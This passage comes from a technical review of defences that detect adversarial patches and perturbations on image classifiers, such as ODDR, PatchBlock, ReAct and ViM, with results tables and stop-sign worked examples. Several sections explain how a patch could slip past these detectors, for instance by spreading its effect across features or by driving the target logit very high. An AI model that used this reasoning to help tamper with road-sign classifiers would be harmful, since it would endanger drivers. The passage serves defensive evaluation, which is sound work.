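Choosing features at random works less well when there are many features and an attack disturbs only a few of them. If just one of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features is abnormal, each cut has a 1 in 2,048 chance of using it. An image passes through at most 800 cuts in a forest of 100 trees of depth 8, so in about two thirds of such forests, none of those cuts uses the abnormal feature. Even if the attack disturbs 100 features, the image passes through an average of only about 0.4 cuts per tree that use one of them.

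Liu, Ting and Zhou nevertheless found that the forest works well on high-dimensional problems with many irrelevant attributes, though their tests predate today's image networks. The calculation is a worst case, because network features overlap in what they measure and an attack rarely changes only one. It still explains why a forest may do better with a few well-chosen numbers than with the whole feature vector.

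Another weakness is that each cut uses only one feature, so it runs parallel to the axes of the feature space. Suppose two features, both between 0 and 10, always rise and fall together in clean images. An attacked image at $(2, 8)$ is clearly abnormal, but no single cut separates it from the clean images because 2 and 8 are both ordinary values. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) notes that isolating points takes many such cuts when features depend on each other in complex ways.

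Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, let the cuts run at any angle. Each split uses a random direction $w$ and a random point $p$, and sends $x$ to one side if

$$(x - p) \cdot w \le 0$$

A single diagonal cut can isolate the image at $(2, 8)$. Allowing diagonal cuts also removes artifacts that axis-parallel cuts create in maps of the score. Hariri and colleagues found no appreciable difference in computing time between the two methods.

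This may matter for a stickered stop sign, which could have some feature values typical of stop signs and others typical of speed-limit signs, so that only their combination would be unusual.

However, angled cuts do not solve the problem of too many features. Suppose all 2,048 features are independent with the same spread, and an attack shifts one by 20 standard deviations. Along a random direction, the shift is typically only $20/\sqrt{2048}$, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the forest also doesn't rescale directions by their variance, so it is likely to miss the traces that Kamoi and Kobayashi found in directions where clean images hardly vary. With the method in the 2026 paper, users can tilt the random cuts to make the forest more sensitive to chosen features, but they need some idea of which features an attack will disturb.

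### Two numbers per image

*Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of high dimensionality by giving the forest only two numbers per image. Both come from a small autoencoder trained only on clean images. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it.

The first number is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the image and its rebuilt version. The second measures how much the classifier's output changes when it receives the rebuilt image instead of the original. On CIFAR-10, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities $p$ and $q$, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$. On ImageNet, it is 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 otherwise.

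The reconstruction error and the prediction change respond to different attacks. The autoencoder reconstructs strong noise badly, which raises the error. It tends to filter out weak noise, which changes the classifier's prediction. In a case study on CIFAR-10, images attacked with PGD had unusual errors but ordinary prediction changes. Images attacked with Carlini–Wagner, a digital attack that searches for a very small change that causes a misclassification, had ordinary errors but unusual prediction changes.

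The forest had 100 trees and was trained on 400 clean images. The table gives the share of attacked images the forest detected. All the attacks add noise to the pixels digitally, and BIM applies FGSM repeatedly.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 100% | 98–100% |
| BIM | 100% | 64–66% |
| DeepFool | 83% | 61% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 79–85% | 60–84% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector wrongly flagged 10% of clean images. It caught 95.6% of attacks on average, while NIC, a detector that needs a separate model for each layer of the classifier, caught 81.5% at nearly the same false-alarm rate.

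The ImageNet results are much weaker. The test used 50 clean images, and the reported precision implies that the detector flagged 14 of them, or 28%. Some of these false alarms probably come from the second number, since a slight loss of detail can change the predicted class of a clean image when there are 1,000 classes. The noise was also strong, as even the mildest FGSM and PGD attacks could change each pixel's value by a tenth of its full range, about six times the limit that Lorenz and colleagues used. The attackers did not know about the detector.

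A physical patch would probably be harder for this detector to catch than strong noise, because the detector sums reconstruction error over the whole picture. If a sticker covers 2% of the picture and its pixels have ten times the reconstruction error of the rest, the total rises by only 18%. Physical attackers also design patterns to survive distance and blur, so the autoencoder's mild smoothing is unlikely to restore the original prediction.

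### No single best score

Tests of other outlier scores give an idea of what to expect from the classifier's own features. In *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023) tested the maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. They found that no detector was best in every case. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a ResNet classifier, LOF was best at detecting images of house numbers and the softmax probability was best at detecting CIFAR-100 images. With a WideResNet, the Mahalanobis distance was best at both.

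They also varied how they turned a layer's output into features. Besides the usual average over all positions in the image, they tried taking the largest value, weighting some positions more than others, keeping only the most active region, and joining averages from several layers. None of these was always best either, but the choice could matter a lot. For MobileNetV2, a small network, using several layers raised LOF's AUROC on house numbers from 76.1% to 92.7%.

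Taking the largest value seems promising for patches, because a strong response at one position survives instead of being averaged away. Walkowiak and colleagues did not test patches. They combined all three scores and five kinds of features using a small neural network, and tested the result on digital attacks against a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. These are the AUROC figures, with the three single scores computed on averaged features:

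| Attack | Softmax | Mahalanobis | LOF | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.8% | 86.2% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| FGSM | 68.7% | 73.4% | 70.7% | 93.0% |
| Square (random square-shaped changes) | 80.2% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 90.2% |
| DeepFool | 79.8% | 63.6% | 60.2% | 83.9% |
| OnePixel (changes a single pixel) | 75.5% | 61.2% | 55.4% | 82.1% |

LOF detects PGD almost perfectly but does little better than chance on OnePixel, the most localised attack in the test. The extra kinds of features clearly help, since the combination reached only 76.3% on FGSM with averaged features alone. However, like the layer weights of Lee and colleagues, the combining network was trained on examples of the attack it then had to detect.

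### Looking for the odd part of a picture

A patch that barely changes the average over a whole image may still stand out from its surroundings. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find suspicious regions and simplify them before the classifier receives the image. The defence works with any classifier, and it needs no training images because it uses the rest of the picture as the normal data.

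ODDR cuts the image into overlapping squares of 20 by 20 pixels, moving 10 pixels at a time. A 224-by-224-pixel image yields 441 fragments, each described by 1,200 colour values. An isolation forest built only from that image's fragments gives each fragment an anomaly score. ODDR selects the 15% to 20% with the highest scores and looks for clusters of overlapping fragments among them. It then places a square mask over the centre of each cluster.

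The final step uses singular value decomposition to reduce the information under the mask. The decomposition expresses the region as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength, and ODDR keeps only the strongest. For example, if the strengths are 50, 30, 15 and 5, keeping 80% of the information means keeping the first two patterns. The coarse shapes and colours remain, but much of the fine structure that fools the classifier disappears.

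A patch can change nearly every pixel in a fragment, so almost any pixel the forest picks may be unusual. This makes the 1,200 values per fragment less of a problem than the 2,048 features per image. But axis-parallel cuts mainly detect unusual pixel values, such as very bright or saturated colours, and are less suited to detecting ordinary colours in a strange arrangement.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested ODDR on ImageNet photographs with digitally inserted patches. The Google Adversarial Patch, the design from the original 2017 demonstration, lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 81.2% to 39.26%. ODDR raised it to 79.1%, against 64.34% for Jedi, the best rival quoted in the paper's abstract. The full results include a slightly stronger rival, the team's own earlier defence, which reduces information without using a forest:

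| Patch attack | No defence | Jedi | Reduction without a forest | ODDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Adversarial Patch | 39.3% | 64.4% | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| LAVAN | 10.1% | 54.6% | 59.4% | 74.1% |
| GDPA | 56.4% | 61.5% | 60.2% | 73.1% |

LAVAN trains its patch on many images and positions, while GDPA generates a new pattern and position for each image. The last two columns differ by about 13 to 15 points, which is a rough estimate of how much finding the outliers adds.

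### Is the patch really the oddest region?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked their assumption by measuring the Mahalanobis distance between each fragment of a patched image and the image's overall distribution. The distances formed two groups, with the patch's fragments much farther out than the rest. This is direct evidence that the patch was unusual, but it comes from a single example.

ODDR can detect a patch even if it isn't the most anomalous region of the image. ODDR selects the 66 to 88 most anomalous of the 441 fragments, while a patch of 38 by 38 pixels, the smallest size tested, touches between 25 and 36. The patch's fragments only need to be among those selected and form a large enough cluster.

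That could still fail in a cluttered scene. A street with shop signs, reflections and hard shadows might contain more than 88 clean fragments that score higher than the patch. In a simple scene, such as a speed-limit sign against a clear sky, the oddest region may be the digits, which the classifier needs.

ODDR also selects fragments in every image, attacked or not. At least 30 of the selected fragments are clean even when ODDR finds the whole patch, and all of them are clean when there is no patch. Requiring clusters removes some of these false alarms, and the mild simplification limits the damage from the rest. On clean ImageNet photographs, ODDR lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 81.2% to 79.8% and of a ResNet-50 from 78.4% to 77.3%. These losses are small, but a road-sign classifier may depend more on small details than an ImageNet classifier.

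Naturalistic patches, which attackers make with image generators to resemble real objects, test the assumption more severely. The available results are for networks that locate people in a scene, and are measured by average precision, which accounts for both missed people and false detections. On INRIA, a set of pictures of uncontrolled outdoor scenes, ODDR achieved about 82% against an ordinary patch but 65% against a naturalistic one. Jedi achieved 63% against the naturalistic patch and corrected a larger share of the successful attacks, 51% compared with 47%. ODDR's lead was much larger on the indoor CASIA pictures, where it achieved 87.5% and Jedi 67%.

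The team also designed a patch to blend in, by keeping the mean and spread of its pixel values close to those of clean fragments. The two groups of distances merged into one, which made the patch hard to isolate. The patch was also much weaker, lowering the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 only from 78% to 73%, and accuracy with ODDR was 76%. This suggests a trade-off between fooling the classifier and blending in, but matching the mean and spread is only one way to blend in, and naturalistic patches use another.

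Printing could also change the results. A printed sticker may differ less from its surroundings than a pasted patch does, because it shares the scene's lighting, blur and camera noise, and because printers mute extreme colours. A coloured film over the lens is an even harder case because it leaves no clean part of the picture for comparison.

### A faster version for small devices

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to the small computers in cars, robots and security cameras. It runs on the device's CPU while the classifier runs on the GPU. It uses larger squares, 50 pixels wide, and also measures the mutual information between each square and its neighbours, which is how much can be learned about the pixel values in one from those in the other. In one example image, the patched regions had abnormally high mutual information.

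PatchBlock also replaces the random cuts with targeted ones. For a few randomly chosen features, it searches for the split that best separates the points into two groups, with means far apart and little spread within each group. This is mainly for speed, since good cuts isolate outliers in fewer steps.

Targeted cuts may also help with patches that fill several fragments. An odd fragment that separates from the rest after two cuts has a path length of 2. If nine similar fragments separate together after two cuts, separating them from each other takes between three and four more cuts on average. With ODDR's settings, this lowers the score from about 0.86 to 0.65, although the nine fragments are just as odd as the single one. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021) shows that choosing features or cut points non-uniformly makes such clustered outliers easier to identify.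 The effect did not visibly hurt ODDR, as accuracy with the defence was still 80.3% when the Google patch grew to 50 by 50 pixels.

On ImageNet, with digitally inserted Google patches, PatchBlock raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 3% to 68.65% and that of a ViT from 0% to 77.9%. ODDR reached 75.6% with a ResNet-50, but against a weaker patch that left an undefended accuracy of 38.8%. ODDR's test with the 50-pixel patch is a fairer comparison, and there accuracy rose from 4.5% to 77.8%. PatchBlock therefore appears to give up some accuracy for speed. It takes 0.317 seconds per image, compared with 0.431 for ODDR and 1.133 for Jedi, and uses about a quarter less energy than ODDR. That is still slow for a moving car, which travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds at 50 kilometres per hour.

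### Restoring a label is not the same as detecting an attack

ODDR's 79.1% is the share of patched images classified correctly, not the share of attacks detected. This share can be lower than the detection rate, because a patch the forest finds may still fool the classifier after simplification, or higher, because simplifying only half of a patch may be enough to restore the correct label. Many of the patched images also kept their correct label without any defence.

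Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found a similar gap when they retested defences for object detectors. Average precision on the attacked object was a better guide to a defence's performance than how accurately the defence located the patch.

For a car, the right label may be more useful than an alarm, since the car can stop at a correctly classified sign but may have no suitable response to a rejected image. An operator who wants to find and remove tampered signs needs the alarm. ODDR could provide one by flagging any image whose label changes after the simplification, much as *Nowhere to Hide* uses the change in prediction. With a ResNet-152, this rule would wrongly flag at least 1.4% of clean images, because accuracy on them falls by that much. The rate would probably be higher, since labels can also change from one wrong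 class to another or from wrong to right.

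## Scoring activations and logits with ReAct and ViM

Unlike ODDR and PatchBlock, which alter the image before the classifier receives it, ReAct and ViM work with the classifier's features and logits. Both build on the energy score, which uses only the logits.

### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing the maximum softmax probability with the logarithm of softmax's denominator:

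$$s(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The score $s(x)$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits $z_k$. The energy is $-s(x)$, so a familiar image should have low energy and a high score. When one logit is much larger than the others, the score is only slightly larger than that logit. For the stickered stop sign with logits of 6, 2 and 1, it is 6.02.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and ignores their overall level. Suppose a clean speed-limit sign has logits of 12, 8 and 7. The gaps are the same as for the stickered sign, so the classifier gives "speed limit" a probability of 98% in both cases. The energy scores are 12.02 and 6.02. The two scores are related by

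$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - s(x)$$

The log of the top softmax probability is the top logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Familiar images tend to have higher values of both, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores, which use the log-sum-exp alone, were 11.19 and 7.11.

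Training tends to raise the energy score of training images. For each image, it raises the correct class's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is that class's current probability, and lowers the other logits by the same total amount. The energy score is a log-sum-exp of the logits, which gives the most weight to the largest one, so the score usually rises once the correct class has the largest logit.

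This is only a tendency. The usual training loss for an image of class $y$ is $-z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which stays the same if every logit of that image rises by 5, so the loss does not directly fix the level that the energy score measures. Liu and colleagues describe the energy as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which is a stronger claim than this loss supports.

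In tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing the maximum softmax probability with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six sets of unfamiliar images from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose by only one percentage point, and on photographs of textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. The energy score does not perform better on every network. In Kim and Yoon's ImageNet tests, its average AUROC over three backbones was 73.6%, compared with 80.8% for the maximum softmax probability.

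### Capping the largest activations

An activation is the value of one feature for one image. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) examined the activations of a ResNet-50 just before its last layer. On ImageNet photographs, the average activation was nearly the same for every feature. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, the averages varied much more, and some were very large. Large activations can inflate the logits and give an unfamiliar image a high energy score.

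ReAct limits every activation to a maximum value $c$ and recomputes the logits from the result:

$$\bar f_i(x) = \min(f_i(x),\, c), \qquad \bar z_k = \sum_i w_{ik}\, \bar f_i(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the last layer's weight from feature $i$ to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant for each class. The detector then computes the energy score from the new logits $\bar z_k$. The cap $c$ is a percentile of the activations on in-distribution images. Sun and colleagues used the 90th percentile, which gave $c = 1.00$ for their ResNet-50.

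As a small example, take a network with three features and two classes, whose logits are $3f_1 + 3f_2$ for "speed limit" and $6f_3$ for "stop". A real speed-limit sign activates the first two features moderately. A picture of a cow happens to activate the first one strongly. With $c = 1$, the scores are:

| Image | Features | Logits | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign, before the cap | (0.9, 1.1, 0.2) | 6.0, 1.2 | 6.01 |
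| Cow, before the cap | (2.4, 0, 0.3) | 7.2, 1.8 | 7.20 |
| Speed-limit sign, after the cap | (0.9, 1.0, 0.2) | 5.7, 1.2 | 5.71 |
| Cow, after the cap | (1.0, 0, 0.3) | 3.0, 1.8 | 3.26 |

Before the activation cap is applied, the cow gets a more normal score than the sign. The cap lowers the sign's score by 0.3 points and the cow's by almost 4, so with a threshold of 5, the detector now accepts the sign and flags the cow.

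On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ReAct was a large improvement when it appeared in 2021. The best earlier method in the comparison had an average FPR95 of 56.5%. These are the figures for the energy score with and without the cap:

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, energy score | FPR95, with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 55.7% | 20.4% |
| SUN (scenes) | 59.3% | 24.2% |
| Places (scenes) | 64.9% | 33.9% |
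| Textures | 53.7% | 47.3% |
| Average | 58.4% | 31.4% |

The improvement was smallest for textures. That may be particular to this network, since FPR95 on textures fell from 58.1% to 38.4% in the same test with MobileNet, a smaller network.

ReAct's performance depends on the height of the cap. Average FPR95 was 44.6% with a cap at the 99th percentile, 31.4% at the 90th and 74.6% at the 65th, which is low enough to remove much of the evidence for real classes too. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise, so they did not need real examples of unfamiliar objects. Other backbones need different caps. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that the 99th percentile worked much better for the two main networks they tested. Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 above 99% for ReAct on several ResNets.

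The cap also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. Sun and colleagues point out that a system can avoid this loss by using the capped activations only for detection. Once an image passes detection, the classifier can label it from the original activations.

### Why the cap affects unfamiliar images more

Sun and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. They treat the activations of familiar images as draws from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with negative values set to zero. The cap then lowers the average activation by

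$$\sigma\,\phi(a) - (c-\mu)\,(1 - \Phi(a)), \qquad a = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$ and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below $a$. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the reduction is 0.04 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.20 for $\sigma = 1$. Doubling the spread makes the cap remove almost five times as much. For unfamiliar images, they use a curve with a longer tail on the high side, which increases the reduction further.

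Reducing the activations more also reduces the logits more on average if each class's weights sum to a positive number. Adding the same constant to all the weights can ensure this without changing any class probability, and Sun and colleagues report that doing so helped detection. Adding the constant changes the energy score, however, because it raises every logit by the constant times the sum of the features. Two classifiers that always give the same probabilities can therefore differ in how well their energy scores detect unfamiliar images.

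The model does not explain the large activations, which Sun and colleagues trace partly to batch normalisation. This step, used in many networks, subtracts a feature's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. If a feature has a training average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a raw value of 0.75 becomes 1, but a raw value of 2 from an unfamiliar image becomes 6.

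To test this, they recomputed the averages and standard deviations from a batch of iNaturalist pictures. The activations became as regular as those of ImageNet photographs, and AUROC rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. A deployed detector could not do this, because this requires identifying the unfamiliar images in advance. Batch normalisation cannot be the only cause, since networks with two other kinds of normalisation had similarly irregular activations.

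### An extra logit for unfamiliar content

The energy score is computed only from the logits, so it misses any change in the features that doesn't affect them. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space affect no logit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that altered images heavily while changing their features only along such directions. The altered images looked unlike anything in the training data, but the classifier remained confident.

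ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds this missing information to the energy score. It first moves the origin of the feature space so that the constants $b_k$ drop out of the logits. With the weights in a matrix $W$ and the constants in a vector $b$, the shifted features are

$$g = f(x) - o, \qquad o = -(W^\top)^{+}\, b$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The logits are now simply $W^\top g$, exactly so if the class weight vectors are linearly independent. The new origin is therefore the point where all logits are zero, which need not be the average of the training features.

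The next step finds the directions in which training images have most of their feature content. Put the shifted features of the training images into the rows of a matrix $X$, and compute the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. The remaining ones form the columns of a matrix $R$, and the length of the part of $g$ along them is the residual:

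$$r(x) = \lVert R^\top g \rVert$$

Wang and colleagues set $D$ to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for smaller ones. The results changed little over a wide range of values of $D$.

The residual and the logits are on different scales, so ViM multiplies the residual by a constant $\alpha$. It computes this constant once, from $K$ training images:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} r(x_i)}$$

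This makes the scaled residual as large, on average, as the top logit. ViM then treats it as the logit $z_0 = \alpha\, r(x)$ of an additional "virtual" class and computes that class's softmax probability:

$$p_0 = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

A high probability $p_0$ marks an abnormal image. Ranking images by $p_0$ is the same as ranking them by $\alpha\, r(x) - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, the scaled residual minus the energy score, so ViM flags an image if its residual is large compared with its logits.

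For example, a new network might have three features, with logits $2f_1 + 1$ for "speed limit" and $2f_2 + 1$ for "stop". The new origin is $(-0.5, -0.5, 0)$. If the first two directions form the principal subspace, the residual is the size of the third feature. If training images have an average top logit of 10 and an average residual of 2, then $\alpha = 5$.

| Image | Features | Logits | Residual | Virtual logit | $p_0$ |
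|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign | (4.5, 0.5, 1.8) | 10, 2 | 1.8 | 9 | 27% |
| Cow | (3.5, 1.0, 2.6) | 8, 3 | 2.6 | 13 | 99% |

Because of how ViM sets $\alpha$, a clean image's virtual logit is often close to its top logit, so $p_0$ can easily reach 50%. The clean sign's 27% is therefore not the probability that the sign is abnormal. As with the other scores, the threshold has to come from clean images.

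Both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance respond to content in directions where training images have little. But ViM needs no class labels, and it weights those directions equally, whereas the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each. ViM was also much faster in Wang and colleagues' test, scoring 17,632 images in 1.5 seconds compared with 2,135 seconds for their version of the Mahalanobis distance, not counting the time the network took to compute the features.

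They tested ViM on four sets of unfamiliar images. These are AUROC figures for BiT, a large ResNet trained on ImageNet:

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 81.1% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| ReAct | 90.6% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| Residual alone | 97.7% | 76.8% | 84.1% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 89.3% | 90.9% |

The residual detects textures very well but species poorly, while ViM performs well on both. Texture images had an average residual of 8.16, compared with 4.65 for iNaturalist, where ReAct did better than ViM. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that ViM gains less when unfamiliar images have small residuals. ViM has done better than ReAct in later comparisons of unfamiliar images. Across the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested, ViM's average FPR95 was 41.9%, compared with 51.0% for ReAct.

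### Patches that cause a few large activations

The papers on the energy score, ReAct and ViM tested these methods on unfamiliar images, not attacked ones. The claims below about patches are inferred from the formulas, except where a source reports a measurement.

ReAct should work best if a patch changes the class by driving a few activations very high. There is some evidence that patches produce strong features. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that universal patches, which work on many different images, usually give deep feature vectors very large norms (lengths). Their defence, which limits the norm, made several convolutional networks more robust to patch attacks by someone who knew the network.

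However, a large norm can come from a few large activations or many small ones. A vector whose only nonzero activation is 30 has the same Euclidean norm as a vector with 900 activations of 1. With a cap of 1, ReAct would reduce the 30 to 1 but leave the second vector unchanged.

The network from the ReAct example illustrates the difference. A clean stop sign might have features of $(0.1, 0.1, 1.0)$ and an energy score of 6.00. The original classifier labels all three patched versions in the table "speed limit". After the cap, the threshold is again 5.

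| Effect of the patch | Features | Score before the cap | Score after the cap | Class after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large activation, sign partly hidden | (3.0, 0.1, 0.5) | 9.30 | 3.85 | Speed limit |
| One large activation, sign fully visible | (3.0, 0.1, 1.0) | 9.34 | 6.07 | Stop |
| Two moderate activations, sign partly hidden | (1.0, 1.0, 0.5) | 6.05 | 6.05 | Speed limit |

ReAct flags only the first sign. It doesn't flag the third because the patch spreads its effect over two features, so their activations stay within the cap, as those of a real speed-limit sign mostly do.

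The second sign passes because the cap removes most of the patch's effect, and the remaining evidence gives the correct class, "stop", with a normal score. If the system then labels the sign from the original activations to preserve accuracy, the patch takes effect again and the system outputs "speed limit". A system that kept the capped logits would output the right class. It could also raise an alarm whenever the cap changes the class, although this would sometimes flag clean images too.

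ReAct is limited as an attack detector because it removes unusually large activations without reporting them. Other defences use these activations as a sign of tampering. In *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues measure how many standard deviations internal features are above their usual values, and use this to find and mask the pixels of the adversarial object.

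*SpaNN* (2025) looks for patches in the activations of the first convolutional layer, applying several thresholds to produce a set of binary maps. ReAct instead caps activations in the last hidden layer, because Sun and colleagues found that early layers distinguished unfamiliar objects less clearly. Early layers may be more useful for detecting patches, because a patch's effect is still confined to one part of the activation map.

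A ResNet-50 averages its final features over a grid of 49 positions before ReAct caps them. An activation of 20 at one position and 0.5 at the other 48 gives an average of 0.9, just below the cap of 1. The *PatchGuard* argument that a patch must produce abnormally high feature values may not hold here either, because a patch can influence an ordinary ResNet's features at many positions and may not need an extreme value at any of them.

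The batch normalisation explanation better fits changes that affect the whole image. A coloured film over the lens could shift a feature's raw values everywhere, while a small sticker directly changes them only in its own area.

### Patches that leave the principal subspace

ViM should do better than ReAct against a patch that adds unfamiliar content without extreme activations. Texture photographs have large residuals, which supports this expectation, but a patch covers only part of the image. An optimised patch may partly make up for its smaller area by having a stronger effect than ordinary texture.

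An attacker does not need to leave a large residual to raise the target class's logit, since real images of that class have a high logit and stay mostly within the principal subspace. The size of the residual a patch leaves has to be measured for each attack and network.

The residual must also rise by enough. ViM's score increases only if $\alpha$ times the rise in the residual exceeds the rise in the log-sum-exp. In the ViM example, each additional unit of residual offsets five units of logit. Here are two patches that produce the same residual on a stop sign:

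| Stop sign | Logits (speed limit, stop) | Residual | Virtual logit | $p_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 10 | 1.8 | 9 | 27% |
| First patch | 12, 6 | 3.4 | 17 | 99% |
| Stronger patch | 20, 6 | 3.4 | 17 | 5% |

Both patched signs have nearly twice the residual of the clean sign. ViM flags the first, but it scores the second, which has the stronger patch, as more normal than the clean sign.

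### When a high logit outweighs the warning signs

Many physical attacks try to make the classifier choose a specific class by a wide margin. The patches in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) work in many scenes and under many transformations. An attacker optimising for such conditions has a reason to raise the target class's logit well above what one clear photograph requires, because blur, distance and printing will reduce it.

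The energy score depends on the size of the logits as well as the margin between them. A patch can cause a misclassification by raising the target class's logit or by lowering the others. Logits of 6 and −10 give a top probability of almost 100% but an energy score of only 6, which may be lower than for most clean signs. The energy score and ViM should therefore detect attacks that mainly suppress the true class more easily than attacks that mainly raise the target's logit.

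ReAct limits how far a patch can raise a logit. In a network whose features are never negative, no capped logit can exceed

$$b_k + c \sum_i \max(w_{ik}, 0)$$

In the ReAct example, this limit is 6 for each class, so the energy score cannot exceed 6.69. In a real network the limit is much looser, because a clean image reaches the cap on only a minority of its features. A patch that brings more of the target's features up to the cap can still score higher than a clean image of that class. Lorenz and colleagues digitally attacked one square of each ImageNet photograph and measured AUROC well below 50% for both ReAct and ViM with a ResNet-50. This result is consistent with high logits outweighing the other evidence.

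ViM's result for a sign with a printed patch could change from one video frame to the next. When the sign is far away or at an angle, the patch may only just change the predicted class, and the wrong class's logit may be too low to offset a large residual, so ViM might flag the sign. Close up and in good light, the same patch could produce a much higher logit, and ViM might accept the sign in the frames where the classifier is most confident of the wrong answer.

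## Training a detector on known patches

ViM can accept a strong patch because nothing in its formula is specific to patches. The alternative is to train an ordinary two-class classifier to tell clean images from patched ones.

### Why examples of patches should help

Patches have a good deal in common because the attacker has to override the rest of the picture from a small area, which tends to produce dense, high-contrast patterns that end abruptly at a border. Some of the defences that Zheng and colleagues compared already rely on such cues. One looks for intense variation between pixels, another for high entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the pixel values are) and another for unusually strong activations. The researchers argue that an attacker who suppresses the entropy or the activations also weakens the patch. A trained classifier could learn these cues from examples, along with others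 that nobody has thought of.

A detector can also learn from examples of patched images which directions in feature space matter. Suppose a ViT produces 768 independent Gaussian features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a patch shifts them by 3 standard deviations in one direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 768 directions. It averages 768 for clean images, with a standard deviation of about 39, and the patch raises the average by only 9, so the AUROC is 56%. A linear detector that has learned the direction of the shift ignores the others and has an AUROC of 98%.

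A different patch may shift the features in another direction. In the table, every patch shifts them by 3, and the trained detector's threshold is halfway along the shift it learned. The detector accepts 93% of clean images, and its accuracy is the average of that figure and the percentage of patches it catches.

| Direction of the new patch's shift | AUROC, distance | AUROC, trained detector | Patches caught | Accuracy |
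|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the training patch | 56% | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| 60 degrees away | 56% | 86% | 50% | 72% |
| At right angles | 56% | 50% | 7% | 50% |

Whether training helps depends on how closely new patches resemble known ones. In an encouraging result from general anomaly detection, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that an ordinary classifier needed only 256 random abnormal images to beat the best specialised methods on ImageNet. However, those images showed other kinds of content, not familiar objects with patches on them.

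### Training on one patch and testing on ten

Ojaswee, Agarwal and Ratha (2023) built a dataset of patched images to test such detectors and concluded that unseen patches are hard to defend against (*Benchmarking Image Classifiers for Physical Out-of-Distribution Examples Detection*). A related workshop paper by Ojaswee and Agarwal, *Robustness Benchmarking of Image Classifiers for Physical Adversarial Attack Detection*, describes such an experiment in detail. They took 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and made ten copies of each, digitally adding a different patch to each copy, for a total of 4,000 clean and 40,000 patched images. The patches came from ImageNet-Patch, and each targets a different class, such as banana, typewriter or sock.

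They fine-tuned four image classifiers, which means they continued training existing networks, to label images as clean or patched. Each detector trained on a single patch, and they then tested it on all ten. These are the average accuracies over the ten possible training patches:

| Network | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 78.2% | 71.6% |
| VGG16 | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.8% | 70.2% |
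| NASMobileNet | 70.6% | not reported |

All the detectors were trained on ImageNet photographs, so the COCO column shows their performance on both new scenes and new patches. The new scenes lowered Xception's score by almost 7 points but the other two networks' scores by at most 1.5.

Results varied much more between patches. After training on one patch, VGG16 averaged 80.6% on ImageNet with a standard deviation of 20.3 points. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, it must have scored about 60% or less on at least one patch. NASMobileNet was more consistent, and its accuracy was only 3 points lower on unseen patches than on seen ones, but on seen patches it was at least 17 points behind the other networks.

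### Near-perfect on seen patches, much worse on unseen ones

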